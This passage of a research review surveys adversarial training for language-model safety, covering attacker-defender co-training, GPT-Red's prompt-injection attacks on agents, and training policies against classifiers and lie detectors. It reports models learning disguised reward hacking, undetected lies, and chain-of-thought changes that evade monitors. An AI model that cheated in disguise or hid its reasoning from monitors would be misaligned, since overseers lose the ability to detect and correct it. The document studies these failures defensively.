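AdvGame's full version far outperforms Self-RedTeam, but separate weights probably explain only part of the lead. The version with numerical scores also has separate weights, and it beats Self-RedTeam by only 2 points on HarmBench and 5 on DAN, though by 19 on WildJailbreak. Even these differences could come from AdvGame's changed objectives or its larger judge, a prompted model with 32 billion parameters compared with WildGuard's 7 billion. Testing AdvGame with shared weights would isolate the effect of separate weights, but the paper's ablations do not include this test.

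AdvGame's other design choices matter a lot. When Paulus and colleagues stopped using slow-moving copies, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, higher than Self-RedTeam's rate. Having the judge score replies one at a time raised it from 8.5% to 30.8%. Much of AdvGame's success therefore depends on a method for stabilising training rather than on its game theory.

The result also varies with the model and the attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, at 42.0% compared with 32.3%, and answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. GCG, an automated attack that can produce unreadable text, succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame's Qwen model and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam's. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame for attacks in readable language, and it does much better against them. PAIR, for instance, succeeded 7.2% of the time against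 AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam.

### Freezing one side at a time

MAGIC uses separate weights for the attacker and defender but keeps rewards close to Self-RedTeam's. AdvGame updates both models in the same step, whereas MAGIC trains the defender for a number of steps with the attacker frozen, then trains the attacker with the defender frozen. Each model therefore learns against a fixed opponent during its turn.

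Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker to overcome its refusals, using rewritten prompts that cover 20 strategies, with reasoning that explains each rewrite. They then use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model writes several outputs for the same input and training compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward for output *i*, while *r̄* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. During the defender's turn, the outputs are different replies to one attack. Suppose the defender writes four replies to a harmful prompt. Three refuse and earn 2 each, while the fourth is harmful and earns −2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so each refusal gets an advantage of 0.58 and the harmful reply gets −1.73. During its own turn, the attacker writes several versions of one seed, and training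 favours those that did best against the frozen defender.

MAGIC's judge, Qwen3Guard, counts controversial replies as harmful. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward plus a reward for using the right format. It gets no reward for preserving the seed's meaning, but MAGIC still uses the seed's label to decide whether the defender should have refused. This can cause label drift. If the attacker rewrites a harmful seed as an innocent question, the defender gets a higher reward for refusing it than for answering it. The attacker's initial training and the KL penalty probably limit such rewrites.

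On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 36.3% before training, 23.7% with Self-RedTeam and 5.5% with MAGIC. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 70.1%, 44.2% and 19.8%. These figures somewhat overstate MAGIC's performance because Qwen3Guard, which provided MAGIC's training rewards, also scored the tests. With GPT-4o as the judge and PAIR as the attack, the rates were 44.4%, 31.9% and 25.3%, so MAGIC's lead over Self-RedTeam was only 6.6 percentage points.

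PAIR succeeded about 45% of the time against the original model in both AdvGame's and MAGIC's tests, so their results can be roughly compared. AdvGame cut the rate to 7.2% and MAGIC to 25.3%. Since both use separate weights for the attacker and the policy, the difference again suggests that separation alone helps modestly and that AdvGame's use of comparisons and slow-moving copies helps more.

Neither of the two papers reproduced Self-RedTeam's reported gain against DAN. Liu and colleagues report that training their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced DAN's success rate from 39.0% to 22.2%. When Paulus and colleagues tested the publicly released version, they found no change from 36.3%, and Wen and colleagues found a change of less than half a percentage point. The released weights may differ from those behind the published figures, or the judges may score DAN replies differently. Comparisons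 that use the released version as a baseline may therefore understate what Self-RedTeam can do.

### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

All three systems depend on the idea that an attacker that learns trains a better defender than a fixed one does. Each research team tested this, and the table shows the share of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded after training. The models and judges differ between rows, so only the two figures within each row are comparable.

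| System | Trained on fixed attacks or against a fixed attacker | Trained against a learning attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (14B, with ordinary examples) | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| AdvGame (7B) | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC (7B) | 12.7% | 19.8% |

MAGIC reports the opposite result. Its policy resisted more attacks when the attacker was frozen than when the attacker kept learning, but it answered fewer of the harmless disguised prompts, 91.6% compared with 96.8%. The gap was wider on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, at 81.2% compared with 94.5%. With no attacker, the policy resisted attacks as well as it did with a frozen one, but it answered only 49.6% of the harmless disguised prompts. Training the attacker in MAGIC therefore mainly helped the policy avoid refusing harmless requests.

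That is worth having, though it isn't the usual argument for co-training. It also makes the three results hard to combine. A developer can adjust the thresholds of two classifiers to give them the same false-positive rate, but a policy has no such threshold. One version of a policy may therefore resist more attacks because it recognises them better or because it refuses more requests of every kind. AdvGame's improvement on HarmBench, from 5.1% to 4.7%, was far smaller than its improvement on WildJailbreak. Training the attacker seems to help on balance, but the effect depends on the rest of the system.

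### Rewards for a policy that has to finish a task

Refusal is rarely the right defence for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. If a web page contains a planted instruction, the agent should ignore it and get on with the user's request. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained agents for this situation. Their attacker can plant text at several points during a task, and it sees how the agent responded to earlier attempts before writing the next one. A program checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the agent finished its task. The defender's reward is

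$$R_D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the attack failed and the agent finished the task} \\ -0.2 & \text{if the attack failed and the agent did not finish} \\ -1 & \text{if the attack succeeded} \end{cases}$$

The +1 is the only positive reward, so it encourages the agent to finish the task safely. The −1 applies whether or not the agent finishes, so an agent that buys the right item but leaks a password gets no credit for the purchase.

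The −0.2 discourages the agent from protecting itself by giving up. Suppose that if the agent carries on, it has a chance *s* of finishing safely and a chance *q* of being compromised. Its expected reward is then

$$s - q - 0.2\,(1 - s - q)$$

Giving up earns −0.2, so carrying on is better when 1.2*s* is greater than 0.8*q*, which means *s* must be more than two thirds of *q*. An agent with a 30% risk of compromise would do better to carry on if its chance of finishing safely is above 20%. If giving up carried no penalty, that chance would have to be above 30%. If the penalty for giving up were as large as the one for compromise, the agent would have no reason to stop, however great the risk. The rewards therefore determine how much risk the agent should accept, and these values favor fairly bold behavior. They might suit an agent that books restaurants better than one that moves money, for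 which a developer could make the penalty for compromise much larger.

The attacker gets a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a failed attempt in the right format. Its reward doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes the task, so it gains nothing from disrupting the task alone. This avoids the easy wins that Paulus and colleagues saw in zero-sum games.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate attackers and defenders, both starting from the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Each side faced a mixture of current and earlier opponents, so the defender kept practicing against old attacks. After this co-training, two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out tasks while the trained attackers tried to mislead them. The researchers kept demonstrations in which the stronger model resisted the attack and finished the task, added some successful runs without an injection,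 and fine-tuned the defender on 5,760 examples.

The table shows how each version handled an attacker that adapts during a task but no longer updates its weights.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished safely under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Defender alone, fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, current opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training, current and earlier opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
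| The same, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Co-training produced less than half of the drop in attack success from 41.3% to 0.2%. Most of the drop came after the agent copied stronger models. Fine-tuning the original model on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks, without co-training, reduced attack success to 15.0%, which is lower than co-training alone achieved.

Co-training still improved the demonstrations. Training the original model on demonstrations collected under the trained attackers reduced the success rate of attacks on it to 6.0%. Training the co-trained defender on demonstrations collected under fixed attacks gave 9.0%, and training it on those collected under the trained attackers gave 0.25%. Both sets had the same number of examples from the same stronger models. The attackers appear to have been at least as useful for collecting examples as for training the defender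 directly.

The agent was less secure in other tests. When four saved attackers had two attempts each at every task, at least one attempt succeeded on 5.0% of tasks. On AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, attack success fell from 37.4% to 15.8% after co-training and then only to 14.1% after the demonstrations. The demonstrations had almost eliminated successful attacks in the familiar tests, so much of what the agent learned from them was probably specific to those attackers and tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers built on a different base model might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

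### GPT-Red and a population of defenders

OpenAI used a similar reward on a much larger scale in GPT-Red. Each exercise starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and the program selects one of several defenders. The attacker may change one tool result or a few files that the defender will read. It can test drafts of its attack on the defender and revise them, but only the final version counts. The defender then resumes the task with the attack in place. To earn its reward, the defender must resist the attack and complete the original task, and the attacker must achieve its assigned goal within the rules.

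Wallace and colleagues use several defenders because an attacker facing only one tended to settle on a narrow type of attack. Training against a varied group rewards the attacker for finding each defender's weaknesses. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then replayed attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual models.

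They also tested whether a learning attacker helps, in a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge, a set of tasks with conflicting instructions. Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a frozen model, even when the frozen model could test and revise its attacks. This agrees with Self-RedTeam's and AdvGame's ablations. Training only the attacker made it better against its own opponent but worse against others.

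GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 by the time it wrote attacks for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 trained against a strong attacker whose weights had never adapted to GPT-5.6's weaknesses. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the summary Wallace and colleagues published on OpenAI's website. The company keeps GPT-Red's weights separate from those of its public models so that users cannot access its attacking skills, a concern Paulus and colleagues also raised about shared weights.

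OpenAI announced GPT-Red on 15 July 2026, and the full paper appeared the same month. The performance figures, including those reported in the press, come from OpenAI itself. The company does not plan to release the attacker, so outside researchers cannot repeat its main tests.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Some of this gap comes from letting GPT-Red test its drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which lacked GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and substantially better when it could test and revise. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

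GPT-Red also succeeded outside the test scenarios. After practising on a simulation, it attacked a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item for sale at a loss and cancel another customer's order.

Successive models have become much harder for GPT-Red to attack. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, more than 90% of a selection of its strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks of one type that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, its average success rate per attempt was under 4%. This rate is not comparable with the 84% above, which is a share of scenarios.

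In its most impressive result, GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes in the conversation itself. This is an average over all attempts, so it is a poor measure of resistance to the hardest attacks. To test those, Wallace and colleagues kept the more successful half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks out of GPT-5.6's training, along with several datasets and all agentic coding, where the model works on software with tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test, so nearly half succeeded on the worst one. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors, and OpenAI ran at least some of its tests without the additional safeguards that surround a public model. Even so, an agent that obeys anywhere near that share of well-made malicious instructions is not safe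 to trust with unsupervised access to private data.

GPT-5.6 did better against attacks written by people. It resisted every attack in the competition's dataset, including one whose verdict a person had to correct. But the competitors wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

Jessica Ji, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising, but she expects human expertise to remain important. GPT-Red's gaps support that expectation, since it has had less training on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and multi-turn attacks. Human attackers have little trouble with long conversations, and the smaller systems also did worst on them. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, X-Teaming still succeeded on 80% of harmful requests after Self-RedTeam's training and, in a separate test, on 85% after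 MAGIC's.

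## Training the policy against the classifier

A developer can also train a policy against a classifier without an attacker. The policy does its ordinary tasks and loses reward whenever the classifier flags its output. This takes little extra work, because the classifier scores every reply automatically. The policy can learn to behave well or to evade the classifier, and the developer can't tell which from the classifier's scores alone.

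### The penalty objective

Training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \lambda\, p(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *r* is the task reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, *p* is the probability that the classifier flags the reply, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The last term is the KL penalty, with weight β.

In an invented example, a developer trains a coding model on tasks graded by tests. Honest work sometimes fails the tests and earns an average reward of 0.6. Open cheating earns 1, but the classifier flags it 90% of the time. Disguised cheating earns 0.9 and is flagged only 20% of the time. The table shows the total reward for each, excluding the KL penalty. The last column shows the totals after the developer retrains the classifier to flag disguised cheating 60% of the time.

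| Behaviour | No penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 1, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Disguised cheating | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At λ = 1, disguised cheating scores highest, so the penalty has replaced misbehaviour that the classifier usually catches with misbehaviour it usually misses. The same is true for any λ between about 0.14, where disguised cheating overtakes open cheating, and 1.5, where honest work overtakes disguised cheating. A developer who starts with a small penalty may therefore end up worse off than one who uses none. At λ = 2, honest work scores 0.6 and disguised cheating 0.5. With the retrained classifier, honest work scores highest at any λ above 0.5.

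In general, honest work beats disguised cheating when

$$\lambda > \frac{r_{\text{disguised}} - r_{\text{honest}}}{p_{\text{disguised}} - p_{\text{honest}}}$$

A classifier's overall recall on a test set can be a poor guide to what happens when a policy is trained against it. If 95% of the cheating in the test set is open, the original classifier's overall recall is 86.5%, but its 20% recall on concealed cheating determines the outcome of training.

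False positives also affect which penalties work. If the classifier flags 10% of honest work, the penalty λ has to exceed 3 before honest work beats disguised cheating. If the model can also decline the task for a reward of 0.1 with no flags, declining becomes the best option once λ passes 5. The penalty therefore does what the developer wants only when λ is between 3 and 5, a fairly narrow range.

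*IR³* (2026) proposes setting λ automatically. The developer chooses a ceiling for reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the developer did not intend. λ rises when the measured amount exceeds the ceiling and falls otherwise. This is sensible if the measurement is good. But suppose the developer in the example measures cheating by the flag rate and sets the ceiling at 25%. A model that always cheats in disguise has a flag rate of 20%, so λ would fall.

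The KL penalty can keep the policy from shifting to disguised cheating. Suppose the starting policy works honestly 98.9% of the time, cheats openly 1% of the time and cheats in disguise 0.1% of the time. Yun and colleagues' formula for an ideal attacker also applies here, with the total reward in place of the judge's score. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy cheats in disguise about 0.3% of the time. With the same classifier and λ but β = 0.01, it cheats in disguise about 96% of the time.

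As when training an attacker, training can reinforce a behaviour only after coming across it. A method that trains on the policy's own replies can find a rare case of disguised cheating and make it more common. Training on a fixed set of replies provides no such feedback.

### When a lie detector led to honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested most of these conditions in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a chatbot's instructions containing some facts, a user's question about those facts, and two possible replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. They trained a simple lie detector on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples, and then used it to help label the rest.

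The labels simulate raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it. A lie that the detector misses scores 2, the truth scores 1, and a lie that it catches scores −1. Preferences based on these scores train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. The detector therefore affects the policy only through the labels, which is less direct than the penalty above but creates the same incentive to tell lies that the detector misses.

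The table shows three of the trained policies. GPT-4o judged which replies were deceptive. GRPO trains on replies that the policy writes during training, while DPO trains on the pairs in the dataset.

| Training method | Detector's recall | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly once the detector's recall fell below roughly 70% to 75%. More than 85% of replies were then deceptive, and nearly all of those got past the detector used in training. With DPO, deception rose gradually as recall fell and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration, meaning how far the policy can try out new replies during training.

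These results are worse than the average reward for lying would predict. With recall *R*, a lie earns an average reward of 2(1 − *R*) − *R*, or 2 − 3*R*, which is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever *R* is above one third. A detector with 60% recall should therefore have been more than enough if the policy had told lies like those in the dataset. But GRPO moved the policy towards the lies that the detector missed, just as the 20% matters more than the 86.5% in the invented example.

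The KL penalty mattered most when the detector's recall was mediocre. At a recall of about 68%, about 90% of replies were undetected lies when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, but deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β. At a recall of about 91%, β made much less difference, though the detector's false-positive rate was 1%, compared with 0.1% for the weaker one.

A more accurate reward model generally made the policy more deceptive at a given level of recall. The labels reward undetected lies, so a reward model that predicts the labels better also rewards those lies more reliably. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn such patterns from fewer examples. If so, a level of recall that kept their 8-billion-parameter policy honest may not be enough for a frontier model. They found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but that is a small range.

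The experiment uses a narrow definition of lying and doesn't measure how useful the replies were. Its detector read the original model's activations even when scoring the trained policy's replies, so the experiment can't show what happens to a detector that reads the activations of the policy being trained.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) included the score of an activation probe for deception in the reward on coding tasks where models learn to cheat on their own. Some runs produced honest policies, while others produced policies that evaded the probe. Honesty required both a large enough probe penalty and a strong enough KL penalty. The policy's activations also drifted during training when there was no penalty for triggering the probe, so a probe can lose accuracy even if nobody trains against it.

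Other experiments have produced evasion. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in three settings where cheating appears without prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it. The model learned to evade the monitor, though changes to the training design reduced the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when a monitor found a plan to cheat in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

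Recall seems the most useful of these conditions to improve, because higher recall removes part of the reward for evasion. A strong KL penalty or less exploration leaves that reward in place and makes the policy less likely to find it. Both also limit what the policy can learn about its task.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Evasion is a special case of a general problem. In most reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of replies and then scores the policy's replies in place of human raters. If the policy trains on those scores for long enough, it moves towards replies that the reward model overrates.

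Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this when reward models were much smaller than they are now. Human labels are expensive, so they had a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons, and policies trained on the smaller models' scores. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

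$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The score rises, peaks and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps rising. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20. At a divergence of about 148, it is back to zero, and the policy is no better than when training began.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so the decline was gentler. More training data also helped. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. This fits Cundy and Gleave's results if the evasive replies lie far from the starting policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that their finding about the KL penalty may depend on the training settings. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward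 model deliberately, and that the formula might fail for models that can.

How far can a policy safely move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the answer to the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the true quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

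$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *q* is the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt. With *q* at 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 5.3. Allowing a divergence above 5.3 cannot raise the ceiling on improvement, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

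The bound is rather discouraging because it applies to any method that learns from the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of the law with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and that form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The bound assumes that the developer chooses which replies to compare before knowing anything about their quality, so it leaves open whether comparisons of replies chosen because they fooled the reward model would be more useful.

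### Attacking the reward model first

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, collected exactly that kind of comparison. Before training the policy, they trained an attacker to write poor replies that the reward model scores highly. The attacker needs some sign that a reply is poor, and a second reward model provides it. The attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - w R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

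*R*₁ is the score from the model under attack, and *R*₂ is the score from the second model. The threshold *T* is the average score of ordinary replies to the same prompt, and *C* ensures that the formula's lower case always gives a smaller reward than its upper case. With *w* at 10, a reply that scores 2 on the first model and −1 on the second gets a reward of 12. A reply that scores 2 on both gets −18, so the attacker is not rewarded for writing good replies.

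The attacks worked on three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Human judges saw 50 pairs for each model and agreed that the attacker's reply was worse in 79% to 100% of them. The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary reply marked as better than an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack method no longer succeeded.

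Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best scores were only slightly higher in the tests with a gold model, so the main benefit was more time for the developer to stop before quality fell. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect this happened because the attacks were too similar, a familiar problem with trained attackers.

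The method can't find a poor reply that both reward models overrate. It also tests the reward model only against an attacker that has finished training, and the policy may later find other errors.

### Refreshing the classifier on the policy's latest outputs

Another approach is to retrain the classifier or reward model as the policy changes, using judge-labelled samples of the policy's newest outputs instead of an attacker's texts. The policy then continues training on the new scores.

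Gao and colleagues calculated how much this should raise the gold score when applied to reward models. If the policy covers a total distance *d* with *k* reward models in turn, and each is as good near the current policy as the first was near the start, the gold score is *bd* ln *k* higher than with a single reward model. In the invented example, a second reward model would add 1.24 to the peak of 1.79 if the policy stopped at the same distance. Going from three to four would add only 0.52.

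In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly retrained a reward model and a policy over four iterations, using small models. Over-optimisation shrank as they retrained the reward model, but most methods gained little after the third iteration, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked far better than the alternatives, although it takes more compute with each iteration. Restarting from the original policy each time was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve, while policies that continued from earlier versions often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Improving the reward model may therefore not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier one.

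*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated the reward model at every training step. Its policies solved mathematics problems, and the reward model compared each solution with a reference answer. A simple program also checked the answers. The answers it marked correct were correct 96% of the time, but it identified only 63% of all correct answers because it could not parse unusual formats.

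At each step, the policy wrote 16 solutions per problem and trained on the reward model's scores. Cooper then picked one solution the program had confirmed as correct and used a language model to turn it into a wrong one. It trained the reward model to score the correct version higher. The table shows the average accuracy of a small Llama model on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy |
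|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% |
| Checking program alone | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 42.7% |

Training on the fixed reward model left the policy much worse than it was before training. The fixed model's average score climbed to nearly 1 as the policy's accuracy collapsed, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was succeeding. Cooper prevented this collapse, but it did only half a point better than training with the checking program. That program gave Cooper correct labels that the policy could not easily influence, and nothing comparable exists for judging whether medical advice is dangerous.

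It's also not clear why Cooper works. The wrong solutions in its training pairs come from a language model that alters correct ones, so the reward model never trains directly on the replies the policy used to exploit it. Perhaps regular training on the policy's own correct solutions is enough to keep the scores accurate, or perhaps a reward model that keeps changing is harder to exploit. Comparing Cooper with a version that updates the reward model on solutions from the original policy would help separate these explanations.

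Retraining on known exploits does not always work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Habits that the reward model rewarded spread to most replies and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. Retraining the reward model on these habits did not stop them from spreading. Leaving the reward model unchanged and subtracting a separate penalty for each habit worked better, with new penalties added as new habits appeared. The penalties allowed longer training and gave better replies, but a penalty can be added only after a habit becomes visible.

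In all three cases, the developer would have learned almost nothing from the reward model's accuracy, which is the usual test. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 83.3% to 84.0%. Cooper's reward model stayed at around 89.7%, close to the 89.4% of the fixed model that failed badly. The unsuccessful retraining moved accuracy from 78.5% to 78.6%. Bukharin and colleagues say that the only reliable measure so far is how long a policy can train before it starts exploiting the reward model, which is slow and requires some other way to detect the exploitation.

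Labelling the newest outputs is the hardest part of refreshing a safety classifier, and refreshing it with a poor judge can increase the reward for evasion. Suppose the developer in the coding example collects 100 cases of disguised cheating and the judge recognises only 30. The other 70 enter the training data as harmless. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, its loss is lowest when it gives every case a probability of 0.3. At λ = 1, disguised cheating then earns a reward of 0.6, the same as honest work. If the judge recognises only 10 of the 100, retraining lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, and disguised cheating earns a higher reward than before.

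*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that updating the scoring model keeps it relevant to what the policy currently writes, but the two can settle on the same shortcut if they adapt to each other without outside evidence. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) add a separate "auditor" model to detect such shortcuts. While a policy searches for weaknesses in a frozen reward model, the auditor learns to recognise the resulting replies from the reward model's internal activations. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others. The exploits transferred too, and a policy trained to game coding tasks became more sycophantic without any reward for flattery.

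### Whether to train on a detector at all

The argument for using detectors in training is that the ordinary reward is often wrong. If raters prefer pleasing lies or tests can be gamed, training without a detector teaches the policy to misbehave. Careful human review of every example would fix this but costs too much. Cundy and Gleave calculate that, if the policy does not adapt to the detector, using the detector to choose which examples to review produces an honest policy with fewer reviews than choosing at random. Their better detectors did lead to mostly honest policies.

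The argument against training on a detector is that its flags become less reliable as evidence of misbehavior. In the coding example, a model trained without a penalty cheats openly, and the classifier flags it 90% of the time. The developer sees that something is wrong and can repair the tests. With λ = 1, the model cheats just as much but is flagged only 20% of the time, and the developer could mistake the lower rate for progress. Cundy and Gleave accept much of this argument. They consider it generally unwise to train against a monitoring measure, and studied the practice largely because they expect developers to adopt it for cost reasons.

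The disagreement depends partly on whether the developer can fix the underlying reward. If a detector reveals that the tests are easy to game, repairing them is better than penalising the policy when the detector catches it gaming them. When the flaw lies in what human raters like, it is harder to fix, and a detector with high recall may be the best correction available. The disagreement also depends on how much harm a missed case would do. Occasional undetectable flattery is a nuisance, but a policy that has learned to hide sabotage from its monitors is much more dangerous than one that attempts it openly.

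Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors with recall above 90%, limiting exploration, keeping a strong KL penalty and keeping other monitors out of training to check for evasion. Those monitors need to make different mistakes from the one used in training, but safety classifiers tend to share blind spots. Lowering the original detector's threshold can sometimes help. Many of the undetected lies in one evasive policy scored below the threshold but well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false positives.

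A held-back monitor can also become less reliable with reuse, even if it is never part of the reward. Suppose training always produces an evasive policy, and each one has a 20% chance of passing the monitor by luck. A developer who discards every policy that fails and trains another has an 89% chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. The monitor works as a check only if the developer responds to a failure by changing the training, and even then a pass becomes less convincing each time the monitor is reused.

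The Qwen Team included its guard's verdict in the hybrid reward described earlier. Anthropic's papers on Constitutional Classifiers present the classifiers, including the activation probe in the latest version, as guards around a finished policy rather than a source of its reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought to keep monitoring them. Refreshing the reward model is much less controversial, and Wolf and colleagues describe it as widespread in industry.

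Cundy and Gleave report that developers of reasoning models are using ever smaller KL penalties, because a strong penalty limits how much the model can learn. This trend departs from part of their advice. In their experiments, a small penalty was safe only when the detector caught about 90% of lies.

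## What happens over many rounds

Few experiments have followed a red-teaming loop for long enough to show whether repeated retraining eventually leaves the attacker with nothing to find. Self-RedTeam and DuoGuard both include proofs that seem to support this possibility, but game theory also shows that a loop can run forever without making progress.

### The loop as a game

Liu and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam as a game. The attacker π_A writes a prompt *x*, the defender π_D gives a reply *y*, and a reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1. A harmful reply scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. The attacker tries to make the average score low and the defender tries to make it high:

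$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a particular opponent. A developer who freezes one model and trains the other is trying to find a best response to the frozen model. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so if the loop reached one, further training of either model alone would not improve its performance against the other.

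Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. If one prompt drew a harmful reply, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's average score to −1, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

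The proof assumes that a refusal scores 0 and counts as safe, and "safe" means only that the reward model rates a reply as safe. The proof also allows an equilibrium in which the attacker sends only prompts that deserve a refusal and the defender is useless because it refuses every prompt. Finally, the proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply per prompt, whereas a language model's replies to the same prompt can vary randomly. If 70% of a defender's replies to a prompt score 0.5 and the other 30% are harmful and score −1, the average is 0.05, so the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt.

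In practice, Self-RedTeam adds rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the seed's meaning. Liu and colleagues treat these requirements, and a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless prompts, as limits on what each player may do, and say that the theorem still holds. This claim seems unjustified, because the proof relies on an attacker that repeats one prompt forever and a defender that refuses everything, and the limits appear to forbid both. To repair the proof, they would have to assume that some permitted defender is always safe without refusing harmless prompts, which is roughly what the training is supposed to produce.

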